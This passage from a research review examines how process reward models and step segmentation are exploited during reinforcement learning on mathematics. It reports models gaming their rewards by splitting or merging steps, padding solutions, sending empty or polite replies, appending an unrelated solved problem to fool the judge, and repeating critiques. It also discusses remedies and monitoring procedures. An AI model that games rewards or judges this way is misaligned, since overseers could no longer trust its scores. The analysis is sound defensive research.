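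The formula suggests a second reason, which is that padding a failed solution dilutes its penalty. The penalty applies only to the steps marked incorrect, and GRPO averages over the tokens of each solution. If the judge marks 3 of 10 equally long steps, the penalty covers 30 per cent of the text. If the model pads the solution to 40 such steps and the judge still marks 3, it covers 7.5 per cent.

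The table shows the average accuracy of each scheme on MATH-500 and two years of the AIME competition. Before this stage of training, the model's accuracy was 29.7 per cent.

| Reward scheme | How it uses the marks on steps | Exploit observed | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict only | Not at all | None involving steps | 41.1 |
| Step-augmented | Share of correct steps, weighted 0.4 | Step inflation | Lowest of the four |
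| Global Step-Reward | Each mark divided by the number of steps | Step reduction, if there is no step penalty | 41.2 |
| Selective Advantage | Removes credit or blame that a mark contradicts | Step inflation, if there is no step penalty | 44.0 |

The accuracies for the last two schemes presumably come from versions with a step penalty, because Rahman and colleagues say the exploits occur without one. They give no formula for the penalty, so another team could not tell how strong it has to be or whether it also discourages useful steps. Selective Advantage's lead is also small. If it came entirely from the two AIME sets, it would amount to two or three of their 60 problems.

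The verdict-only reward and Global Step-Reward scored equally, so including marks on steps in the reward added almost nothing. Reading step by step, however, made the judge much better. With the same verdict-only reward, accuracy was 34.0 per cent when the judge marked steps without giving reasons and 33.5 per cent when it gave only a verdict. A developer can therefore have the judge examine every step but base the reward on a single verdict, which leaves the model little to gain from moving its tags.

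### Sums, baselines and minimums in training

Cheng and colleagues trained three models, including the same Qwen2.5-Math-7B, with a PRM that had learned from human labels. Their program cut solutions at blank lines. They first used the standard form of credit in reinforcement learning, in which each step receives its own score plus the scores of all later steps:

G_t = r_t + r_{t+1} + … + r_n

One of the paper's training examples is a nine-step solution about rotating a complex number. The first three steps outline a plan, and the other six carry it out, with mistakes. The PRM gave the planning steps 0.97, 0.75 and 0.99, and the working steps 0.90, −0.53, 0.70, −0.70, −0.22 and −0.32. Each step's credit is the sum of its own score and all later scores, so the first step gets 2.54 and the third gets 0.82. All six working steps get negative credit, even the solution's fourth step, which the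 PRM scored at 0.90, because the mistakes after it lower its total.

Training therefore made plans more likely and calculations less likely. The model learned to list the identities and simplifications that might help, under a heading for each step, without ever putting in the numbers. Training collapsed at round 25, and by round 80 the average score on five benchmarks had dropped from 39.5 per cent before training to about 30 per cent. A run that also rewarded checkable answers collapsed at the same point.

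To prevent this, Cheng and colleagues replaced the sum with a minimum. If step w has the lowest score in the solution, the credit is:

G_t = min(r_t, …, r_n) if t ≤ w, and 0 if t > w

In the example, the lowest score is −0.70 at the seventh step. Steps 1 to 7 all get −0.70, and the last two get 0. A good plan no longer earns anything if the solution that follows it fails. In practice the researchers used a smooth approximation, which multiplies each score by a weight that grows as the score falls:

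r_i* = r_i × exp(−r_i / T) / Σ exp(−r_j / T)

When T is small, almost all the weight goes to the worst step, so a program can still add up the weighted scores and get close to the minimum score.

Even with these weights, the number of steps still affected the result through the baseline. Training methods usually subtract a baseline so that a solution earns credit only for doing better than others in its group. In one version, Cheng and colleagues subtracted the other solutions' average reward per step from every step, so when that average is positive, each extra step increases the total amount subtracted. Suppose the average is 0.1 and two solutions each have a total reward of 0.5. A solution with one step ends up with 0.5 − 0.1, or 0.4, while a solution with ten steps ends up with 0.5 − 1.0, or −0.5.

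The model responded by avoiding blank lines, so the program treated the whole solution as one step. In a published example, the model calculates the length of a line in a triangle through a long series of equations with no blank lines, and gets √545 instead of the correct answer, 30. The PRM could give the whole solution only one score. Cheng and colleagues removed the incentive by calculating the baseline per token and dividing by the maximum length allowed, so that the number of steps no longer affected the calculation.

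With the minimum and the new baseline, training was stable for more than 200 rounds, and the model averaged 49.3 per cent on the five benchmarks. At about round 270, the PRM's scores rose while the share of right answers fell sharply. The model had begun to reply with "Thank you", "Happy Birthday" or nothing at all. The PRM scores each step using only the text up to that step, so it gave these replies high scores even though no solution followed. Using the minimum does not prevent this, because every step of real work adds a risk of a low score that a polite remark avoids.

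Cheng and colleagues saw this in every run that relied on the PRM alone, and consider it inevitable with PRMs of this kind. They got their best average, 53.3 per cent, by adding checkable answers for about 800 of the 8,000 problems. An empty reply to one of those problems gets no reward from the answer check. Training with checkable answers for every problem and no PRM averaged 48.3 per cent, and needed about three times as many rounds to reach the same accuracy on MATH-500.

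The size of the improvement from 49.3 to 53.3 is less certain than its direction. Nearly all of it comes from one competition with 40 questions, where accuracy rose from 60.0 to 82.5 per cent. The average on the other four benchmarks rose by only 0.6 points. The combination also came first by 2 and 3 points for the two other models the team trained.

### Repetition that counts as new work

Models can also inflate the number of units that are not steps of a solution. In *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained models as judges that compare two replies to a request, write critiques of them and pick the better one. The training reward includes a bonus if the critiques resemble human ones.

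The team first measured resemblance by recall, the share of the human critiques that also appear in the model's list. A longer list covers more points, and recall does not penalize irrelevant ones, so the model learned to write far too many critiques. The team then switched to F1, which also accounts for precision, the share of the model's critiques that match a human one. This worked at first, but after long training the model began to repeat identical critiques. Its outputs became very long, and the process reward rose while the model got worse at choosing between replies.

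Repetition could raise F1. Suppose a person made two points, and the model makes one of them plus one irrelevant point. Precision and recall are both 1/2, so F1 is 0.5, and the model misses the bonus, which requires a score above 0.5. If the model states its good point three times, and the scoring program counts each one as a match, precision rises to 3/4 while recall stays at 1/2. F1 becomes 0.6, and the model gets the bonus. Wang and colleagues changed the scoring instructions so that the scorer first checks for repeated arguments. They describe both episodes only briefly and give no figures, so it is unclear how far the reward rose or how well the check worked.

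Cheng and colleagues had less success with a filter for repetition. In a run with doubled PRM rewards, long and highly repetitive solutions began to reach the right answer at round 361, so they passed the answer checker. Training collapsed four rounds later. The researchers tried using a program to detect repeated strings of text and giving those solutions no reward, but the model learned to repeat itself in different words. Filtering repetition by its surface form has the same weakness as using punctuation to define steps.

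### Crediting the text before the first mistake

Han, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *CLIFF*, use only one boundary per failed solution. A judge that has already solved the problem reads the solution with its sentences numbered, and names the first one with a genuine mistake. Everything before that sentence is the correct prefix. The method, called Cliff, gives these advantages to the tokens of each solution:

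- A_cor − b, if the solution is right
- λ × A_cor − b, for the correct prefix of a failed solution
- A_inc − b, for the rest of a failed solution

A_cor and A_inc are the advantages that GRPO would give to right and wrong solutions. The constant b makes the average over all tokens zero, and λ sets how much credit the prefix receives. The table shows the results for a group in which half the solutions are right, all have the same length, and the failed ones go wrong halfway through.

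| Text | GRPO | Cliff, λ = 0 | Cliff, λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right solution | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| Failed solution, before the first mistake | −1.00 | −0.25 | 0.50 |
| Failed solution, from the mistake onwards | −1.00 | −1.25 | −1.50 |

The formula does not include the number of sentences, so a model gains nothing by splitting the same text more finely, except perhaps credit for a few more words in the sentence where it goes wrong. If it wrote everything as one long sentence, it would lose credit for the whole prefix. A model can exploit this reward by adding harmless text before its mistake. With λ at 1, each added token earns as much as a token in a right solution.

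Han and colleagues derive two conditions that rule this out when b is positive. A correct solution must always have a higher total advantage than a failed one, and a failed solution must not be able to raise its total by lengthening its prefix. The first holds if λ is below the ratio of the average length of correct solutions to the maximum allowed length, about 0.3 in their runs. The second requires λ × A_cor ≤ b. Since b was only about 0.05, they set λ to 0. The correct prefix then receives −b, a very small penalty, so Cliff does more to protect correct reasoning from large penalties than to reward it.

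They also treat any solution that reaches the length limit as wrong from its first token. Without this rule, a solution that never made a mistake but also never finished could count as one long correct prefix.

The experiments support the choice of λ = 0, though less clearly than the theory does. With a strong judge, a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model averaged 65.7 per cent on mathematics and 1,506 tokens per answer with λ at 0, compared with 64.0 per cent and 1,959 tokens with λ at 1. But with λ at 0.5, which breaks both conditions, the answers were slightly shorter than with λ at 0, so breaking the conditions does not always cause padding, even though meeting them is sufficient to prevent it.

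Training can still favour longer answers when λ is 0. By Han and colleagues' analysis, GRPO lengthens answers only if right solutions are longer than wrong ones. If half of each failed solution is sound, Cliff lengthens answers whenever right solutions are more than half as long as wrong ones. Answers from the model trained with ordinary GRPO averaged 1,279 tokens. Those from the model trained with Cliff were 18 per cent longer, but also 4 percentage points more accurate, so some of the extra length may be useful reasoning.

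Whether added text counts as padding depends on the judge. Under Cliff's instructions, the judge must treat repetition and gibberish as mistakes but never flag a step for being unnecessary or verbose. In Rahman and colleagues' study, two steps of the inflated 39-step solution explain that each number is written in base b. A judge following Cliff's instructions would have to accept those steps as part of a correct prefix.

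The judge also has to find the right sentence. The strongest judge came within one sentence of the human choice in about 80 per cent of cases, but a 32-billion-parameter Qwen judge with a correct reference solution did so in only 57 per cent. Locating the mistake appears to help. When the strongest judge gave only a verdict on each solution, average accuracy was 62.4 per cent, barely above the 61.7 per cent for GRPO with an answer checker. In Rahman and colleagues' study, by contrast, the verdict-only reward and Global Step-Reward scored equally. The results differ perhaps because Cliff's boundary affects which text gets the blame without introducing a step count.

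Han and colleagues trained for only 200 rounds. Cheng and colleagues' models also looked stable at round 200 but failed around round 270. Rounds are not equivalent across studies, but a longer run would be a better test of Cliff's resistance to reward hacking.

### Exploits of the segmentation and exploits of the judge

Some of these exploits depend on where the step boundaries fall, and others depend on what the judge misses. The test is whether the exploit would still work if the boundaries moved but the text stayed the same. A solution in one pair of tags would lose its advantage under Global Step-Reward if it were divided into ten steps, so that exploit depends on the boundaries. "Thank you" would not be a solution however it was divided, so that exploit depends on the judge.

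In the clearest exploit of a judge in Rahman and colleagues' study, a model trained without rules about format attempted the set problem, then added an unrelated problem that it could solve. The judge assessed the added problem and gave full marks. The exploit did not involve steps. In one case, the right answer to the set problem was 204, but the response ended with a correct multiplication of a matrix by −1/2. Accuracy on the benchmarks fell almost to zero. The exploit also worked on a judge that gave only a verdict, though it took about 400 rounds instead of 50 to 100. Rahman and colleagues prevented it by withholding the reward unless a response had exactly one answer and nothing after it.

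| Exploit | Where the extra reward comes from | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Splitting sound steps | Segmentation: the reward uses the share of correct steps | Pay for the verdict only, or add a step penalty |
| Whole solution in one pair of tags | Mainly segmentation: the reward divides by the number of steps | Step penalty |
| One enormous step without blank lines | Segmentation: the baseline charges for each step | Baseline per token |
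| Plans without solutions | Both: the PRM favours plans, and the sum adds up their scores | Minimum instead of sum |
| Empty or irrelevant replies | Judge: it cannot see that no solution follows | Checkable answers for some problems |
| Added problem with a known solution | Judge: it assesses the wrong problem | Rules about format |
| Repeated critiques | Judge: it accepts repeats as new points | Check for repetition before scoring |

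A remedy for one kind of exploit often doesn't fix the other. Replacing the sum of step scores with the minimum did not stop the PRM from giving empty replies high scores, and checkable answers did not fix training that used the sum. Format rules kept added problems out of the solutions but did not control how many steps the model tagged. A developer who sees the reward rise while accuracy falls therefore has to read some of the solutions before choosing a remedy.

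The models that solved problems in these studies had at most 7 billion parameters, and they worked almost entirely on mathematics, where a program can check the answer and expose the exploit. Larger models might find the same exploits sooner, or be scored by judges that are harder to fool. In subjects without checkable answers, the reward could rise in the same way without the developer seeing a drop in accuracy.

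Another remedy is to limit when step scores count. Agrawal, Liu and Huang (2026), in *VeriGate*, found that training on the minimum or the product of step scores raised the PRM's scores while the share of right answers stayed flat. Their method uses an answer checker to set the reward whenever a group contains both right and wrong solutions. The PRM's scores count only when every solution is wrong, since GRPO would otherwise learn nothing from the group. This keeps the PRM's scores from overriding a known right answer, but the PRM still has a large role because, before training, their 7-billion-parameter model failed every attempt on 42 per cent of the problems in one training set and 79 per cent in a harder one.

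For those problems, Agrawal and colleagues credit each step with the sum of its own score and all later ones, then subtract the average credit over all steps in the group. They prove that raising every credit in a group by the same amount, or rescaling them all by the same factor, does not affect training. Extra steps, however, change the credits only in the solution that contains them. Suppose a group has two failed solutions, one with three steps and one with six, and the PRM gives every step 0.9. The credits run from 2.7 down to 0.9 in the short solution and from 5.4 down to 0.9 in the long one, with an average of 2.7. The first three steps of the long solution are above average, while no step of the short one is. Training can therefore still reinforce splitting a solution into more steps, and these problems have no right answer available to correct it.

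## Scoring at several unit sizes and choosing among them

The reward methods described so far divide each solution in one way, so any quirk in that division affects every score. Some researchers instead train PRMs on units of several sizes. An overseer can apply part of this idea by scoring traces at one main unit size and using other sizes as a check.

### Merging steps and training from large units to small

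*Coarse-to-Fine Process Reward Modeling for Mathematical Reasoning* (Hu, Ouyang and colleagues, 2025) addresses redundancy in reasoning steps. Several steps in a row can be correct but add nothing new, yet a process reward model (PRM) learns to reward each of them. Without checking which steps are redundant, the method merges each run of C consecutive steps into one unit, with no overlap between units, and gives the unit the label of its last step. The PRM trains on the largest units first, then on smaller ones as C shrinks, and finally on single steps. In use, it scores single steps.

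Suppose a labeller marks sentences 3 to 6 of the theatre trace as bad, because they make the mistake or carry it forward, and sentences 8 to 12 as good. Merging then gives these units:

| Window | Bad units | Good units |
|---|---|---|
| 4 sentences | 1–4 | 5–8, 9–12 |
| 3 sentences | 1–3, 4–6 | 7–9, 10–12 |
| 2 sentences | 3–4, 5–6 | 1–2, 7–8, 9–10, 11–12 |

Sentences 5 and 6 state a wrong number of seats and a wrong number of tickets. They belong to a good unit when the window is four sentences long and to bad units when it is shorter. The paper's own example has the same feature. It is a seven-step solution with mistakes in steps 4 and 7. A window of four or two steps puts step 4 at the end of a unit, which makes the unit bad, while a window of three puts it in a unit that ends with the sound step 6. (The paper prints a plus sign beside the four-step unit, but its rule and its explanation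 both make the unit negative.)

Hu and colleagues trained PRMs on PRM800K, a public set of solutions with human labels for each step, and used them to choose the best of 8 to 64 solutions to each problem. They tested two Qwen models, three training objectives and two sets of mathematics problems. Adding merged pairs raised average accuracy in all twelve comparisons, by 0.5 to 3.4 percentage points. The largest gain came with an objective that had started nearly 4 points behind the other two, and most of the other gains were close to 1 point. A window of two or three steps generally worked best. With a window of four, one objective lost its advantage over single steps on one problem set and did worse than single steps on the other.

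The main tests used only pairs of steps and single steps, so "coarse to fine" covered only two unit sizes. Hu and colleagues did not compare their training order with a random mix, so it is unclear whether the order matters.

It is also unclear what merged units add to training. By the paper's definition, a PRM scores a step from the problem and all the text up to the end of that step. The pair made of sentences 3 and 4 therefore has the same input text (sentences 1 to 4) and the same label as sentence 4 alone. Unless the markers between steps make a difference, merging mostly repeats some of the training examples. Training on duplicates of the same single steps would be a useful control, but the paper does not report one.

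### Scoring single steps and pairs

Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2025) want a PRM to give credit when a model corrects itself. In *Towards Hierarchical Multi-Step Reward Models for Enhanced Reasoning in Large Language Models*, they train a hierarchical reward model (HRM) on every single step and every pair of neighbouring steps. A solution with N steps gives N single-step units and N − 1 overlapping pairs. The table shows how they label a pair. Its examples use the same sentence labels as before, with sentence 7 ("Wait, let me check the multiplication") as neutral.

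| Earlier step | Later step | Pair | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | Positive | Positive | Sentences 1–2 |
| Positive | Neutral or negative | Negative | Sentences 2–3 |
| Neutral or negative | Positive | Positive | Sentences 7–8 |
| Neutral or negative | Neutral or negative | Negative | Sentences 3–4 |

This is the same as Hu and colleagues' rule because the later step alone decides the label, with neutral counted as negative. Wang and colleagues label a pair of neutral steps negative to discourage reasoning that makes no progress. The rule also makes a pair negative when a harmless remark follows a sound step.

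A pair of neighbouring units can show a correction only if the correction comes straight after the mistake. In the theatre trace, the mistake is in sentence 3 and the correction in sentence 8, so no pair of neighbouring sentences contains both. No pair of neighbouring paragraphs does either, because the mistake is in paragraph 1 and the correction in paragraph 3.

Wang and colleagues merge only two steps to keep the labelling simple. A unit of four steps might contain one positive, two negative and one neutral step, and they see no clear rule for such mixtures. With three possible labels, two steps can combine in 9 ways and four steps in 81. But their table uses only the last label, so it would extend to four steps without conflict. This would create a harder problem, since a unit with three wrong steps followed by a sound one would count as positive.

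### What the experiments show about reward hacking

Wang and colleagues say that HRM reduces reward hacking, a claim Hu and colleagues do not make. Wang and colleagues' main evidence is an experiment in which a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model attempted PRM800K problems. At each step Qwen proposed N continuations, and the reward model picked one. As N increased from 2 to 24, accuracy fell from 70.0 to 57.7 per cent with an ordinary PRM but rose from 72.2 to 80.0 per cent with HRM.

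The PRM's fall in accuracy is a plausible sign that it is weak, because a larger set of continuations is more likely to include one that the PRM overrates. But every accuracy the paper gives for PRM800K is a multiple of 1/90, so the test set probably had only 90 problems. If so, accuracy fell by 11 problems with the PRM as N increased and rose by 7 with HRM.

The fall also did not recur in a second experiment, where the labels came from an automatic search instead of people. As N rose from 2 to 512, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model improved from 47.7 to 72.2 per cent with the PRM and from 50.0 to 76.6 per cent with HRM. HRM was still slightly better.

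The two experiments also defined steps differently. In the first, a step ended with a displayed formula. In the second, the model had to give each step a numbered heading and finish in about six steps. At N = 2 with the ordinary PRM, the 72-billion-parameter model solved 70.0 per cent of the problems in the first experiment and only 23.3 per cent in the second. Wang and colleagues attribute its low scores to the required format, because the model often ignored it and a program then could not extract the answers. Changing how the model had to mark its steps may therefore have affected its scores far more than the choice between PRM and HRM did.

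The best evidence for HRM comes from MATH-500, where it reached 73.6 per cent at N = 512, compared with 68.8 per cent for the PRM. Its advantage on GSM8K was less than 1 point. Training HRM took 120 GPU-hours instead of 84, a small increase given that the automatic search had already taken about 2,457.

Neither study used a reward model in reinforcement learning, which Wang and colleagues say they lacked the resources to do, so the results don't show whether training on pairs would stop a model from splitting or packing its steps. There is reason to doubt that it would, because HRM still scores each step separately when it is used. If a developer rewarded the share of correct steps, splitting correct steps would raise the reward just as it does with an ordinary PRM.

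No independent group seems to have tried to replicate either method yet. Zheng and colleagues describe HRM in their survey but still list PRMs that score at several scales as future work. They suggest separate rewards for correct syntax in a line and for coherent logic in a block.

### Small steps with more text in view

Later work has tried to account for corrections without merging steps. In *GPRM* (Zhang, Jiao and colleagues, 2026), the judge assesses one step at a time, but it also sees the earlier steps, its own verdicts on them and the rest of the trace. It checks whether the step fits what came before, whether later steps make reasonable use of it, and whether it is valid in itself and still helps solve the problem. Showing the judge the later steps cut the share of cases in which it placed the first error at the wrong step from 37.6 to 15.7 per cent, mainly because it stopped flagging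 detours that turned out to be useful.

The method needs a finished trace, so using it while a model is still writing takes extra compute to complete each candidate first. The improvement also varies between tests. The 4-billion-parameter version beat the best earlier 7-billion-parameter PRM in the comparison by 6.5 points on PRMBench, a test of several kinds of step error, but tied with it on ProcessBench, at 74.3.

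A judge that looks ahead has to distinguish detours that later steps use from mistakes that later steps repair. *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* addresses the second case in labels based on whether a model can still reach the right answer when it continues from a step. Such labels pass a wrong step whenever the model corrects the error afterwards. The paper uses another model to detect these corrections and stops counting those successes in the step's favour. This raised the automatic labels' F1 against human labels by 3.3 to 16.4 points, depending on which model wrote the continuations. Training on the corrected labels raised a process reward model's ProcessBench score from 30.4 to 44.3.

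This can coexist with HRM if the two label different units, although it looks like the opposite approach. In the theatre trace, for example, sentence 3 is wrong, but sentences 3 to 8 together reach the right result. The two conflict only when training on the longer unit makes a PRM score the shorter one more leniently.

Passing earlier verdicts to the judge risks spreading one wrong verdict to later steps. In *When the Chain Breaks* (2026), which presents a tool for tracing errors through a model's reasoning, a checker wrongly rejected one statement about sums of consecutive integers. The tool then flagged 18 steps in a row that depended on it. An overseer who counted flagged steps would see 18 problems that all came from one misjudgement.

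### The same judges on single steps and whole traces

*Time to REFLECT* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct comparison of unit sizes. It studied research agents, which are models that search for information and write reports. Wang, He and colleagues inserted one fault, such as a badly reasoned step, into a copy of each real agent trace, then checked whether a judge scored the original above the altered copy. Four models judged whole traces and single steps, as well as final reports and chunks of reports, with and without a detailed marking scheme. Smaller units gave better results in all sixteen comparisons, by 2.8 to 34.3 percentage points. With the marking scheme, GPT-5.4 detected 37.1 per cent of the reasoning faults when judging whole traces and 55.7 per cent when judging single steps.

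Some of this advantage comes from counting ties as failures. A judge that gives a long trace one overall score will often give two nearly identical traces the same score. One model detected none of the faults from whole traces, which is hard to explain except by ties, since guessing without ties would succeed half the time. The test of single steps also showed the judge the altered step, whereas an overseer would have to find it first.

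Judges of single steps and judges of whole traces missed different kinds of fault, and this difference is more informative than the averages. Judges of single steps were better at noticing that an agent had stopped making progress or left out evidence, while judges of whole traces were better at noticing shallow reflection and work that had drifted off topic. A smaller unit is therefore not a safe default for every question.

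### A procedure for an overseer

Nobody has tested the following procedure as a whole. It combines methods that have some experimental support with a few inferences about how to fit them together.

The overseer first writes down the question, then picks the smallest unit a judge can mark for that question. Chi's principle that the unit must match the question supports this, and so do the different blind spots in *Time to REFLECT*. For the theatre trace, three common questions lead to three units.

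| Question | Smallest workable unit | Relevant text |
|---|---|---|
| Where is the mistake? | A main clause | "4 times 36 is 124", in sentence 3 |
| Does the model check its work? | A few sentences | Sentences 7 and 8 |
| Is the trace acceptable? | The whole trace | The slip, its correction and the final answer |

The judge should also read all the earlier text when locating mistakes. Sentences are a reasonable main unit for this task. They are slightly larger than necessary, but a program can find them easily, even in traces full of equations if it keeps each equation whole.

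The evaluated model should not control the segmenter. *Towards Generalizable Reasoning* (2026) has the model tag its own steps during training and rewards it for them, and Rahman and colleagues found that models exploit such tags. *PRPO* (2026) cuts a solution at a set number of points where the model was most uncertain, so the model can't gain by adding cuts, but its probabilities still determine where the cuts fall. A sentence splitter is safer than tags, but the model can still influence it because the model writes the full stops. For training, the overseer should therefore also choose a reward that doesn't depend on the number of units. There is good evidence that models exploit step counts, but it is an inference that an outside segmenter would prevent most of this.

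Next, two people independently divide the same sample of traces into units, and the overseer compares their boundaries. If each sentence is a unit, they should disagree only about equations and fragments. If the unit is a passage of checking, one person might end it at sentence 8 and the other at sentence 9. They need to settle such differences before anyone counts how often the model checks its work.

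The overseer then rescores the sample at one finer and one coarser size, changing only the boundaries and keeping the judge, its instructions and the text it may read the same. Zheng used a similar control in *StrictPRMBench*, varying the rule for combining step scores while keeping the candidates and their step scores fixed. Zörgő, Swiecki and Ruis set a precedent for rescoring when they analysed interviews under nine segmentations. The averages stayed stable, but the results for some patients changed greatly.

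Suppose the overseer accepts a trace if at least 80 per cent of its units contain no fresh mistake. The theatre trace passes when divided into clauses (13 of 14 units are sound) or sentences (11 of 12), but fails when divided into paragraphs (3 of 4). The judge found the same mistake each time, so the different verdicts show that the pass mark suits only one unit size.

Counting the verdicts that flip between unit sizes is more useful than comparing pass rates. If 70 of 100 traces pass when divided into sentences, but 12 of those fail and 10 others pass when divided into paragraphs, the pass rate falls only to 68 per cent even though 22 verdicts have flipped. A judge may also give different verdicts when it marks the same units twice, so the overseer should repeat the sentence scoring as a baseline. If that alone flips 20 verdicts, switching to paragraphs has added little to the judge's own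 inconsistency. Even if no verdicts flip in a sample of 100 traces, the true flip rate could be as high as about 3 per cent.

The overseer should read the flips as well as count them, because several may come from one misjudged statement, as with the 18 flagged steps. For questions about location, comparing quoted text avoids counting "sentence 3" and "paragraph 1" as a flip when both refer to the same passage.

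During training, the overseer tracks the number of steps and words in each solution, along with accuracy on problems that have checkable answers. If the step count changes while the word count stays level, the model is probably splitting steps when the count rises and combining them when it falls. If both counts rise, the extra text may be padding or useful reasoning, and someone has to read it to find out which. Rahman and colleagues saw step counts move in both directions, and Cheng and colleagues' models stopped writing blank lines, so these warning signs do appear in practice, but the counts won't reveal exploits that leave them unchanged.

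### Costs and conflicting verdicts

Scoring at several unit sizes takes more computation. If a judge needs one call per unit, the theatre trace takes 12 calls when scored by sentence and 30 when scored by clause, sentence and paragraph. For long traces, adding a finer size with twice as many units and a coarser one with half as many would bring the total to 3.5 times the original number of calls. Adding them for only 5 per cent of the traces would increase the total by 12.5 per cent. Methods that sample continuations to score a step need even more computation. *ProcessThinker* (2026), which scores steps this way for reasoning about video, gives the amount of computation as its main limitation and also reports that its rewards are sensitive to how the steps are divided.

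Cheaper judges can reduce the cost of scoring at several unit sizes. *Reasoning Jury* reports that its jury of three copies of an open model cost 8 to 16 per cent as much as Claude Opus 4.6 on the same task. Adding another unit size would require one more reading per juror, rather than one for every unit.

Scoring at more sizes also produces conflicting verdicts, and the overseer needs to choose a rule for resolving them before seeing the results. Rejecting a trace that fails at any size is cautious but creates false alarms. If scoring at each of three sizes wrongly rejects 10 per cent of sound traces, and the errors are independent, this rule wrongly rejects about 27 per cent. Rejecting only traces that fail at all three sizes reduces false alarms but lets more errors through. A majority vote can miss faults that show up only in large units or only in small ones.

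Asking a different question at each unit size avoids many conflicts. In *Demystifying Errors in LLM Reasoning Traces* (2025), annotators examined failed attempts to predict what a program would do. They marked the program statement where the reasoning first went wrong, then recorded why the trace as a whole failed. These labels can't contradict each other the way two verdicts on correctness can.

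The prefix labels in *The Weakest Link Tells It All* also help answer the question "Has an error occurred yet?" The correct label for a prefix doesn't depend on how anyone divides the text inside it. The prefix that ends after paragraph 1 is the same as the one that ends after sentence 3, so a judge that labels them differently is inconsistent, and no rule about unit sizes is needed. But prefix labels don't show whether the model recovered, so they don't settle whether to accept the theatre trace.

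In other cases, a simple policy is to use the verdict from the main size and send every trace whose verdict flips between sizes to a human reader. During training, it also makes sense to keep one size out of the reward and use it only for monitoring, so the model has no direct incentive to score well at that size. This suggestion is an inference from how models exploited other rewards, and a judge that makes the same mistakes at both sizes would still miss the problem.

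### The case for one uniform unit

Most work has good reasons to use a single unit size. Li and colleagues labelled only sentences in their December 2025 study of Schoenfeld's episodes because they wanted scale and comparability.

Using one kind of unit allowed comparisons that would have been awkward with mixed units. When Qwen3-32B reasoned before answering, verifying took up 10.5 per cent of its text and exploring 11.6 per cent, compared with 3.4 and 1.0 per cent when it answered directly. In correct solutions, exploration was more often followed by monitoring or fresh analysis, while incorrect solutions tended to continue or stop. Such transitions have a clear meaning only if the same kind of unit is used throughout.

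Li and colleagues calculated those shares by counting the tokens under each label, not the sentences. Splitting a long sentence in two would leave the shares unchanged if both halves kept the same label. Other researchers could use this method to make percentages less dependent on unit size.

Choosing a single unit in advance also prevents evaluators from picking one to suit the results. If they can choose among sentences, paragraphs and whole traces after seeing the scores, they can usually find a size that favours the model they prefer. Scoring at several sizes guards against this only if they report the results for every size.

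A uniform rule doesn't always produce units of similar length, as Cochran's results with blank lines showed, so an evaluator comparing models should check the typical unit length for each. For routine scoring, using one fixed size with occasional checks at a finer and a coarser one keeps scores mostly comparable and adds little work. For a single trace that could lead to a serious decision, such as withdrawing a model, scoring at every size takes trivial extra work.
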